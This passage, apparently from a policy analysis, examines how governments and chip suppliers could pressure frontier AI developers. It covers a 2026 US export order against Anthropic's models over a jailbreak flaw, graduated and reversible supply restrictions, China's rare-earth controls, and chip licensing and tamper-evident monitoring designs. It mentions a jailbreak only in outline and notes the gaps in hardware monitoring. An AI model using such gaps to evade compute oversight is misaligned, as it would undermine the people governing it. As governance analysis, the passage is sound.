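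The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company shut out Americans too. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig believes this was the first time the US government had used export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

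The order did not affect Anthropic's chip supply or computing power. The company kept selling its other models and could still train new ones. The episode is therefore evidence about how a government and a leading developer bargain under pressure, but not about how a developer would respond to losing chips.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

Officials say they imposed the controls because Anthropic would not act. Fortune (2026) reports that they told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and that Bessent had warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he was making a bad decision. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blames the company's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's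 thinking says Anthropic first responded that the flaw was not a real issue and that the company would do nothing.

Distrust had also built up over who could use Mythos. The White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the June order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

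Anthropic disputes nearly every point of blame. It said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release after weeks of joint testing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the problem and had cut off the foreign organisation without being threatened. Anthropic also argued that the flaw was minor. In its later tests, less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable, and every model it tried could produce the one working demonstration of an attack.

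The two sides roughly agree about the timing, since a 90-minute deadline fits the government's claim that it acted quickly after a refusal. They may also be describing the same conversation, in which Anthropic argued that the flaw was trivial and officials took this as a refusal. The deadline left little time to settle the disagreement. Anthropic did not announce a fix until 18 days later, so on that Friday it could comply in time only by withdrawing the models. Officials also reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. If that was the condition for restoring the models, Anthropic could not have met it.

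### The terms of Fable's return

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that, during the talks, officials privately assured Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick partly followed through, writing to the company that its work had "yielded significant progress" and that it could restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place.

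Anthropic's technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government had reportedly demanded a safeguard that nobody could bypass, but it settled for this one, which falls well short of that.

The US government also obtained promises that had little to do with the original flaw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Lutnick said he had secured Anthropic's commitment to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. In its own, longer list, the company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks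 quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

A sceptic could see this as the pattern Pauly warns about, in which a coercer wins one concession and then asks for more. Anthropic presented the promises partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation and partly as its own proposals, and it had long called for this kind of government oversight, so it may have given up little by making them. The same terms would be a much larger D for a developer that opposed such oversight.

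The settlement didn't produce a rule that other companies could follow. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* found it unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, especially on access by foreigners. Some news outlets suggested the government had softened because of criticism from industry and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals. If so, the classifier may not have been the deciding factor.

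### Michael's case for export controls as a stick

In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line. He also handles relations with AI developers as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his version of the June episode: Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model, and within two hours it was under export controls. Michael said this showed the government would act, and that it had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement.

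The episode does support him on p, the chance that the government will punish defiance. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it in under five hours. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that argued, and its behaviour is probably better evidence because it acted without an order. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, it agreed to a government request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners before a wider release.

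One reason for caution is that the order might not have survived in court. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the export laws were not written for publicly available AI services and courts have treated published code as protected speech. Anthropic complied quickly and the government quickly reversed course, which left the question open. A company facing a longer or costlier restriction would have more reason to sue.

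The other reason concerns q, the chance of punishment after compliance. In the same interview, Michael said Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. The Pentagon dispute began when the company sought contract terms barring the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts its models out of military contracts, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. White House officials said the dispute was unrelated to the June order. Even so, a developer deciding whether to comply would notice that Anthropic satisfied one department and remained shut out by another.

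### What other companies could learn

| | ZTE | Huawei | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Washington restricted | Almost all dealings in American technology | Goods under US export rules, then more foreign-made goods | Foreigners' access to two AI models |
| Terms for relief | Published eight weeks after the ban | None agreed | An oral promise, with conditions announced at the end |
| Time until relief | About three months | No relief after seven years | 14 days for some users of Mythos, 18 for the rest of the order |
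| What the company did | Paid, changed its leadership and accepted monitors | Developed its own chips and software | Withdrew the models, added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation |

On a simple reading of the table, companies comply when someone offers them a way out and look for substitutes when nobody does. That fits Schelling's argument, but the three companies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

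Washington's aims probably determined the terms it offered each company. It could describe ZTE's offence as past misconduct that a fine and new managers would remedy. It described Huawei as a continuing threat to national security, and no payment would have made the company less capable. If Washington wanted a weaker Huawei in any case, that would explain why it offered Huawei no terms, and Huawei invested in chips as much because of that aim as because of the lack of terms.

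Huawei could also hold out for longer than ZTE. It already had a chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, when BIS listed it in 2019, and the rules didn't apply to foreign factories until a year later. ZTE had stopped operating in less than a month. Huawei could therefore have rejected the same offer that ZTE had to accept.

Politics also helped ZTE and Anthropic. ZTE got its settlement after the president intervened while dealing with Xi, and a company without such help might have remained under the ban for the full seven years. Anthropic was American, so every week that Fable was offline also hurt Washington. The government had no comparable reason to hurry to allow sales to Huawei again.

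Ross hoped that ZTE's settlement would strongly deter other companies, but they might also draw a lesson that Washington did not intend. A Chinese manufacturer could conclude that breaking US export law is expensive, but also that relying on American parts is dangerous even for a company that means to obey. Huawei's survival then showed that there was an alternative to relying on those parts. An analyst quoted by Fortune thought surviving the ban could even help Huawei win customers in its other businesses.

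The Anthropic case offers an American developer some reassurance, since the government lifted its order once the company had cooperated. But Anthropic says the order came even though it had already let officials test Fable's safeguards and obtained their approval. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling safe and happy. A company can learn from this to answer officials quickly and politely, but it can't work out which technical standard would keep its next model online.

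The reassurance also applies only to demands of a similar size. Anthropic could satisfy the government with about two weeks of engineering and some promises it was largely willing to make. One quick reversal is little evidence that a government would keep its word for years in return for a cap on training.

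## Graduated restrictions: how large each step should be and how fast

A graduated restriction is a limit on supply that the supplier tightens or loosens in steps. For example, a chip supplier might cut deliveries to a developer by a quarter, wait to see what the developer does, and then cut further or restore them. The first cut shows that the supplier is serious but leaves the developer with deliveries it could still lose, and the wait gives the developer a chance to stop the conduct that prompted the cut. By contrast, the US government imposed its whole June 2026 order against Anthropic at once, after a 90-minute deadline, although it lifted the order in two stages.

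### Splitting a threat into smaller ones

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling explains how a threat that nobody believes can become believable if it is divided into small steps. A recipient of foreign aid may doubt that the donor will end the programme if doing so would hurt the donor too. But the donor can make a small cut each time the recipient misuses some of the money, and after a few cuts the recipient will expect the next. Similarly, Taiwan might never stop all deliveries to its largest American customer, but it could hold back one shipment in ten.

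A developer complies with a demand when (p − q)C > D. Suppose a full cutoff would do the developer 100 units of harm (C) and meeting the demand would do it 40 (D). The developer puts the chance of a cutoff at 0.3 if it defies (p) and 0.1 if it complies (q). Complying would reduce the expected harm from a cutoff by 20, which is less than 40, so the developer defies. Now suppose the supplier divides both the cutoff and the demand into ten equal parts. Carrying out one part of the cutoff does the supplier little harm, so p rises to 0.9, while q stays at 0.1. Complying with one part of the demand now reduces the expected harm from a cutoff by 8 and does only 4 units of harm, so the developer complies.

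Graduated restrictions work only if the supplier can divide the demand as well as the punishment. A tenth of a cutoff would not persuade a developer to give up a whole training run, because the developer would lose only 8 from the restriction but 40 from giving up the run. But the supplier could hold back a shipment for each week that a run continues past the agreed limit. In Schelling's example, a man who wants to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it.

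Small penalties also help against a target that breaks the rules a little at a time. Schelling compares this to a child who, told not to go in the water, dips in his feet, then stands up, then starts wading. A developer could exceed a training cap by 2%, then by 5%, and argue each time that the difference was trivial. A supplier that could only threaten a full cutoff would struggle to respond.

The target must be able to tell that a step has happened. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan promised more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not set the base amounts, so nobody could check whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and Schelling thought this made the promise implausible. A chip supplier that announced a 25% cut without publishing its normal delivery schedule would have the same problem, especially if shortages were already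 delaying orders.

### Gradual pressure compared with ultimatums

The political scientist Alexander George studied how governments use threats, with little or no force, to make an adversary stop or undo something it has begun. His book with Simons, *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, contrasts the ultimatum, which combines a demand, a deadline and a threatened punishment, with the "gradual turning of the screw". In the gradual approach, the government announces at the start that it will increase pressure step by step, but sets no urgent deadline.

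An ultimatum can go wrong in at least four ways. The target may think it is a bluff, reject it as humiliating, start a war rather than give in, or accept part of it in the hope that the coercer will settle for less. Gradual pressure should make the first three less likely. It may encourage partial acceptance, but a supplier can make use of that by offering partial relief in return.

The seven American cases don't show that gradual pressure works better. The United States used something close to an ultimatum in four of them, succeeding in Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba in 1962 and failing with Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990–91. It avoided an ultimatum to North Vietnam in 1965 and failed there too. In both successes, President Kennedy limited his demands and offered substantial concessions. This suggests that what a coercer demands and offers may matter more than how fast it applies pressure.

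Iraq is the most useful case for a coalition of chip suppliers. After Iraq seized Kuwait, the UN Security Council tightened economic sanctions in stages. In November 1990 it switched to a deadline backed by the threat of war, partly because President Bush doubted the coalition would hold together for long. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands might also find it easier to agree on a first step than to maintain pressure through a fifth.

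### Small penalties and small concessions

Elinor Ostrom studied how farmers, fishers and forest users manage shared resources. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, she writes that long-lasting systems tend to use graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. The first penalty is often too small to make cheating unprofitable, which puzzled Ostrom because research on crime had stressed costly punishment. She concluded that the first penalty works mainly as information, from which offenders learn that others have noticed and that they can keep the community's trust by making small amends.

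A developer could likewise learn from a week's delay in chip deliveries that its supplier had detected an oversized training run. But the resource users Ostrom studied generally helped write their own rules, and their monitors were usually accountable to them. A developer has no such influence over a foreign supplier, so it may see a light penalty as the start of a campaign against it. Ostrom reports that 73% of 33 later studies gave moderate or strong support to her eight design principles, but that figure does not measure support for graduated sanctions separately.

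In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile powers to reduce tension, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction. One side would take a small conciliatory step, announce it publicly and invite the other to respond. As Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to show a real change. If the other side responded, the first would take a larger step.

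The usual example is Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later, and the two governments soon agreed on a treaty banning atmospheric tests. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The episode is therefore good evidence that concessions can prompt concessions, but weak evidence that a government can follow a planned sequence of them. By autumn, the US government was slowing the exchange, partly because the Soviets had begun to make their own offers and US officials feared losing control.

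Schelling explains why exchanging in instalments can work between parties that don't trust each other. If two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, either could cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Monthly chip deliveries suit this approach, because a developer can comply for a month, receive its chips and then decide whether to continue. But later instalments may be riskier. Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear arms control, cites Wheeler's warning that the temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise from round to round, and notes that Osgood's 1980 revision put much more weight on protection against cheating.

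### How much a smaller delivery slows a project

Suppose a project has 1 million chips and receives another 100,000 each month. The table shows its position after six months, ignoring retired chips. The last two columns estimate how much longer it would take, if the restriction continued, to reach the point that a fully supplied project reaches in six months. These estimates use the two ends of Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, a 3-fold or 60-fold gain per year.

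| Deliveries | Chips after six months | Shortfall | Delay at 3 times a year | Delay at 60 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 1.6 million | None | None | None |
| Cut by a quarter | 1.45 million | 9% | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| None | 1 million | 37.5% | 5 months | 6 weeks |

Cutting deliveries by a quarter barely slows the project, so it can only work as a warning. The supplier can still threaten to withhold the other 75,000 chips a month, but it would have nothing left to withhold after a full stop. Even after a full stop, better algorithms would let the project do 73% more after six months than at the start, at the low end of the range.

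The true delays would probably be longer, because the table assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when the project has fewer chips for experiments. The same percentage cut also does more damage to a project that is growing faster. If OpenAI had lost a quarter of its average 2025 deliveries during the first six months of that year, it would have had about 16% fewer chips by the end of June, rather than 9%.

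### A ladder for enforcing a training cap

A supplier that wanted to enforce a cap on training runs could publish a ladder like this one in advance.

| Measure | What would trigger it | What the developer must do | What the supplier then does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly reports on chips and large training runs | Signs that a run near the cap is planned | Report accurately for three months | Ends the extra reporting |
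| Deliveries 30 days late | A missing or false report | Correct the report and let inspectors check it | Sends the delayed chips and returns to the normal schedule |
| A quarter of each delivery held back | A run that exceeds the cap | Pause the run | Restores the full quantity |
| Newest chips withheld, older ones still supplied | The run continues for another month | Pause the run and let inspectors confirm it | Resumes the newest chips, then the full quantity a month later |
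| Full stop | The run continues for a second month, or the developer hides it | Pause the run and give inspectors continuous access | Resumes older chips at once and newer ones after a month |

The supplier should publish the full ladder of restrictions before imposing any of them. Otherwise each new measure could look like a new demand, and the developer would raise its estimate of q, the chance of punishment after compliance. The supplier should also lift measures as promptly as it imposes them, because a developer that pauses a training run and then waits months for its chips will expect little in return for its next concession.

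As in Ostrom's work, the size of the restriction would depend on how serious the breach is. A late report would only delay chip deliveries, but hiding a large run would end them without any intermediate steps. The supplier would also need to decide which conduct it would not punish. If the cap covers only training, a developer should not lose chips because the supplier dislikes its customers.

The pace depends on how long compliance takes. Schelling observed that compliance is impossible if the deadline is too early and unnecessary if it is too late. Each measure has to last long enough for the developer to comply and for inspectors to check. If that takes four weeks and the supplier applies all five measures in turn, the full stop comes sixteen weeks after the reporting duty. A developer that needs only twelve weeks to finish the run could accept the earlier penalties and still get the system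 it wanted.

### Stockpiling, fast progress and loss of control

Gradual pressure gives the target time to prepare. Lawfare lists being "too incremental" as one of three main reasons US sanctions fail. If a project knew six months ahead that deliveries would stop and doubled its orders, it would gain 600,000 extra chips, enough to replace the next six months of deliveries. A chip supplier can prevent this by holding deliveries to the normal schedule from the first warning. Substitutes are harder to prevent. Huawei had a year to prepare before US export rules applied to foreign factories. An American developer could not replace TSMC in a few weeks, but it might be able to rent chips from other owners in that time.

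Fast AI progress is a more serious problem, because a project could reach a dangerous capability while the supplier was still delaying shipments. Each intermediate measure also lets the project receive more chips than an immediate stop would, which raises s, its chance of winning a race. But a mild first measure gives the project less reason to race, since it can continue with little disruption. Slow escalation therefore suits a project still far from the capability the supplier fears. If the project is close, the supplier would have to start with severe restrictions, and even a full stop might come too late.

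Officials or allies may also turn a partial measure into a total one, as happened to Japan's oil supply in 1941, whether or not Roosevelt intended it. A coalition could also cut supply more than any member intended. If three governments each refuse a quarter of a developer's orders, and each chooses which to refuse independently of the others, only about 42% of the orders get all three approvals. The members could avoid this by letting one office decide for all of them, with licences taking effect automatically unless it refuses them within, say, ten days. Publishing each month's deliveries next to the normal schedule would also let the developer check whether a 25% cut was really 25%. These measures would make an accidental complete stop less likely, though they wouldn't prevent a president or parliament from imposing one deliberately.

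### The AI Futures Project's plan for pacing American developers

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In response, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out four ways to pace development within the United States. Under its proposals, the government would regulate how companies use AI and computing power rather than threaten their chip supply.

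| Limit | How it could change | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | Ends once other limits are ready | Companies could prepare training data for later use |
| At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | The safety share starts at about 5% and rises, and regulators adjust both shares as they measure capabilities | Slows progress mostly at lower capability levels |
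| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Regulators could change the required age | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| A maximum level of existential risk, perhaps 1% a month | Regulators adjust it to new evidence and to China's conduct | Depends on assessors' judgement |

The AI Futures Project would generally introduce these measures in order, choosing either the compute shares or the age rule but not both. The measures go from simple to complicated rather than from mild to severe, so the first may be a complete pause, which the project would skip if catastrophic capabilities seemed far off. A chip supplier starts with mild restrictions because it hopes never to impose the most severe ones, whereas a government regulating its own companies can impose a pause by law and then replace it with something more precise.

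The compute shares would restrict research much more than a chip cutoff would. In the earlier example, a fully supplied project has 1.6 million chips after six months. If it must devote 95% of them to customers and published safety research, it has 80,000 left to improve its models, or the equivalent of 160,000 if safety research helps as much as the AI Futures Project assumes. If deliveries stopped completely, it would have 1 million chips to use as it liked. Yet the compute shares would let it keep growing and earning money from customers, so the demand might cost its owners less. A supplier could perhaps offer normal deliveries in return for such limits, but it would need auditors inside the company, and a home government could arrange that much more easily than Taiwan could.

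The age rule partly solves the problem of fast progress, because it slows research more when AI is improving faster, without any official having to impose another step. A nine-month-old model is nearly as useful for research as a new one when progress is slow, but much worse when progress is fast.

A limit on risk could be better still, since it would slow companies only when that made them safer. But it relies on discretion, and the AI Futures Project admits that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A developer would have to include that possibility in q. The compute shares apply equally to every leading company, so they are harder to abuse in this way.

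The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have less American work to copy. Unless China also slowed down, the government would have about a year to use all of these measures before the companies it was restraining lost their lead.

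## Reversible restrictions: suspended controls, hardware licences and off switches

A reversible restriction is a limit on supply that the supplier can lift soon enough for the target to recover most of what it lost. A supplier can send delayed chips or let a data centre run again, but it can't give a developer back the months it lost while its rivals kept training. Whether a restriction is reversible therefore depends on both how long it lasts and how easily the supplier can lift it.

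### What a supplier can give back

The project in the earlier example has 1 million chips and receives another 100,000 each month. If the supplier stops deliveries for three months and then sends all 300,000 withheld chips at once, the project ends up with as many chips as it had planned, but it does about 13% less computing over those three months. The supplier could make up the difference by lending it another 75,000 chips for six months, although the results would still arrive late. If the supplier resumed normal deliveries without sending the withheld chips, the project would stay 300,000 chips behind.

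To deliver the backlog, the supplier has to either store finished chips while they become outdated or reserve unused factory capacity. If TSMC gives that capacity to other customers, the shortage of memory and packaging will make it hard for the supplier to catch up.

| What the project loses | Can the supplier restore it? |
| --- | --- |
| Deliveries | Yes, if it has stored the chips or reserved the capacity |
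| Permission to run chips | Yes, almost at once |
| Computing time | Partly, by lending extra chips |
| A lead over rivals | Only if something held the rivals back too |
| Customers | Not those who have settled with a competitor |
| Trust | Only by keeping its promises for a long time |

Switching off installed chips is the easiest restriction to lift, but it does harm much faster than stopping deliveries. In its first month, a stop on deliveries takes away the work that 50,000 chips would do for this project in a month. Switching off the project's million existing chips takes away twenty times as much and cuts off its paying customers the same day.

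Permanent losses also weaken the supplier's bargaining position. In the earlier example of a likely punishment and a firm promise, complying reduces the project's expected harm by 80 units, more than the 40 it loses by meeting the demand. But once 60 of the 100 units of harm are permanent, the project can avoid at most 40, and with the same chances of punishment (0.9 and 0.1) complying reduces the expected harm by only 32. A project that would have complied earlier may therefore refuse.

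### The year in which China suspended its rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, phones and weapons. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese exports, puts China's share of magnet manufacturing at 93%. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages.

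On 9 October Beijing went much further. Companies anywhere in the world would need its approval to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese technology. Beijing would refuse most licences for military users and decide semiconductor applications case by case. Evenett cites an assessment that sending an American-made processor to an American laboratory could have required Chinese approval. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

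The new regime was due to start on 1 December. On 30 October Trump and Xi met near Busan in South Korea and agreed a truce. China would suspend the October rules for a year and issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments to established customers. The United States would wait a year before extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, which would have added thousands of Chinese firms. It also dropped a threatened 100% tariff (Fortune, 2025).

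China suspended some rare-earth export controls from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). The law firm Clark Hill counted six suspended directives in *China Hits "Pause" on Rare-Earth Export Controls*. But Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that Beijing had announced no change to its April licensing rules. Beijing had mostly suspended controls it had not yet enforced, while keeping the April rules, which were already hurting buyers.

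Evenett compared China's exports in the first six months of the truce with the same months in the previous four years. China shipped 33.2 million kilograms of magnets worldwide, more than in any of those years. Magnet shipments to the European Union were the largest in four years, and those to Japan were 50% above average. Shipments to the United States, which had negotiated the truce, were 9% below average for magnets and 60% below for mixed and alloyed metals. Evenett suggests that this may be delayed punishment for starting the trade war, but warns that shipments also depend on what buyers order.

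Yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, is stronger evidence because American manufacturers were rationing it. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 333 tons in the eight months before the April controls and 17 tons in the eight months after. Shipments had recovered only to 20 tons a month by February 2026. Smith's *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (September 2026) reported that some Chinese suppliers were refusing American orders because they feared repercussions from Beijing. Suspending a rule therefore may not restore the supply, because exporters have to guess whether the government wants them to sell.

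Buyers also had little idea what would happen when the year ended. An analyst quoted by S&P Global (2026) noted that a White House factsheet in May did not mention this. In September the two governments agreed to extend their truce until 10 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed the extension for rare earths on 9 November, the day before the suspension was due to end. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the ministry's statement gave the new date and no other details.

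Beijing did show some restraint. On 24 November, eight days after Washington announced its rule against Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, the ministry extended the suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But that extension also lasted only two months, compared with a year for the previous one. A short suspension lets a government that wants to keep negotiating repeat the threat at each deadline, but it is much less useful to a manufacturer that has to plan years ahead.

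### Why buyers went on looking for other suppliers

Buyers kept preparing for a cutoff despite the suspension. According to CSIS, the US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth mining, processing and magnets. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for ten years. The EU was setting up a task force to look for other sources before the suspension expired, according to *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety* (Ma, 2026). The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал reported in *Торгова суперечка ЄС і Китаю загрожує Німеччині* (2026) that German companies were stockpiling by September.

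It is too early to conclude, as CSIS does, that China's controls backfired. China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 and could fall to 70% by 2035, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. But part of that decline came from a Malaysian plant that Japan had helped to finance long before these controls. The IEA found that governments have spent much less than they have promised. European carmakers say that for some materials there is "little or no alternative supply base", according to *Brussels wants industry to ditch Chinese suppliers. Businesses are pushing back* (2026). At Busan, Beijing also got the delay to the American blacklist that it wanted.

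Even a much better promise might not have kept these buyers. The IEA estimates that finding other sources of magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, or $6 billion a year. If a full cutoff destroyed $6.5 trillion of production in a year, that investment would be worth making even if the annual risk of a cutoff were only one in a thousand. Stockpiles and substitutes would make the true loss smaller. But if it were only a tenth as large, a risk of one in a hundred would still justify the investment, and no assurance from Beijing could convince buyers that the risk was lower than that.

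Replacing TSMC would take longer and cost far more relative to what is at stake. A leading AI project therefore has no cheap way to insure itself against a chip supplier breaking its promises, so those promises could matter more to the project than China's did to carmakers.

### How a chip licence would work

Hardware licences would give a supplier a hold on chips already installed, because a licensed chip runs only while it has a valid permission. In one design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip each block an essential function unless they find a valid licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. A licence might work like this:

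1. The manufacturer builds into the chip a permanent key for checking the licence issuer's digital signature.
2. The chip generates a random number. The project sends this number to the issuer, with a report or proof of how it has been using its chips.
3. If the issuer is satisfied, it signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. Because the number is new each time, the project can't reuse an old licence.
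5. The chip runs, and deducts each computation from its allowance.
6. The project applies again before the allowance runs out. If the issuer doesn't renew it, the chip stops or falls back to a limited set of tasks.

The chip shuts down if the issuer doesn't renew its licence, so the issuer never has to send a shutdown signal. That makes the threat very easy to carry out, but a strike at the licensing office or a quarrel over its budget could harm a compliant project as much as a deliberate punishment would.

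### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

The project also has to convince the issuer that it has complied. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG that could do this without exposing the project's models or data. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can monitor everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret keys it needs to sign its claims, and can also permanently disable the chip.

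The guarantee processor gives each job a signed receipt recording how much computing it used and what it produced. Processors on different machines can combine their receipts into a more general statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. Suppose a project has promised not to exceed a training cap, and its chips can do 100 units of work in a month. The receipts account for 60 units used to serve customers, 25 for small experiments, 10 for a training run below the cap and 5 idle. Because these add up to 100, those chips had no capacity left for a hidden run. The supplier could learn that the project had complied without learning any of the figures.

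A supplier's promise could be more believable if the supplier learned only whether the project had exceeded the cap. According to Pauly, one reason coercers punish compliant targets is that inspections reveal more than the coercer suspected. A supplier that learned less would have less to react to. The project would lose that protection if its capabilities became obvious in another way, such as through a product release.

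The receipts cover only chips with the right hardware, so the supplier would still need to look for undeclared data centres. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a chip can't detect how people will use its results. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. If nobody can define a rule precisely enough for a machine to check, such as one requiring a model to be "safe", a person may have to examine the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember.

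### What exists now and how long the rest might take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from those governments could use today to those that are still speculative. The table combines the paper's findings with Petrie and colleagues' account of existing security features.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | In use | Don't cover data centres that a project runs itself |
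| Monitoring of electricity use | Usable for finding large sites | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises AI training | 95% accurate with cooperative users | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Performance counters | Already in Nvidia's H100 | Built for debugging and not secured against the owner |
| Confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and lets a chip prove its settings | In use | In 2025 it did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips |
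| Tamper-resistant metering on the chip | No working prototype | Needs development by the leading chip companies |
| Complete flexHEG system | Proposal | Needs metering, secure enclosures and international trust in the design |

The taxonomy cites an estimate that full hardware mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to be in enough chips. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, licences would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

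A leading project might reach that point sooner. If its chip stock grew fourfold each year, as OpenAI's has, and every new chip carried a licence, about 94% of its chips would be licensed after two years. But the supplier could not switch off the older chips the project still had, and those might be enough to race with.

The taxonomy suggests that governments could make the task easier by accepting hardware that reliably shows when somebody has broken into it, rather than requiring hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. Inspectors would still have to visit, and the supplier would need time to respond to a broken seal before the project gained much from the tampering.

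### A switch that is easy to release is easy to press again

Taiwan loses revenue whenever it stops a delivery, so it has a reason to resume deliveries once the buyer complies. But it would lose almost nothing by refusing to renew the licence on a chip the buyer has already paid for. A licence would therefore make Taiwan's threat more believable but remove one of its main reasons for restraint.

Suspicion alone that such a switch exists can cause trouble. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the US government had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell again. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence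 of a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that a built-in shutdown control would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s, which gave officials a way to read private messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Reber did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

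Both sides had other motives. Beijing may have wanted to help domestic chipmakers, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China. But Chinese buyers still had a real problem, because the seller's word alone could not confirm that a chip had no hidden switch.

Petrie and colleagues would address this by publishing the whole design, letting foreign experts examine it and taking sample chips apart to check that they match it. A buyer could then see exactly what the switch does. This would answer the suspicion of a secret backdoor, but not Reber's objection, because someone other than the owner would still have control.

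### Sharing control of the licence

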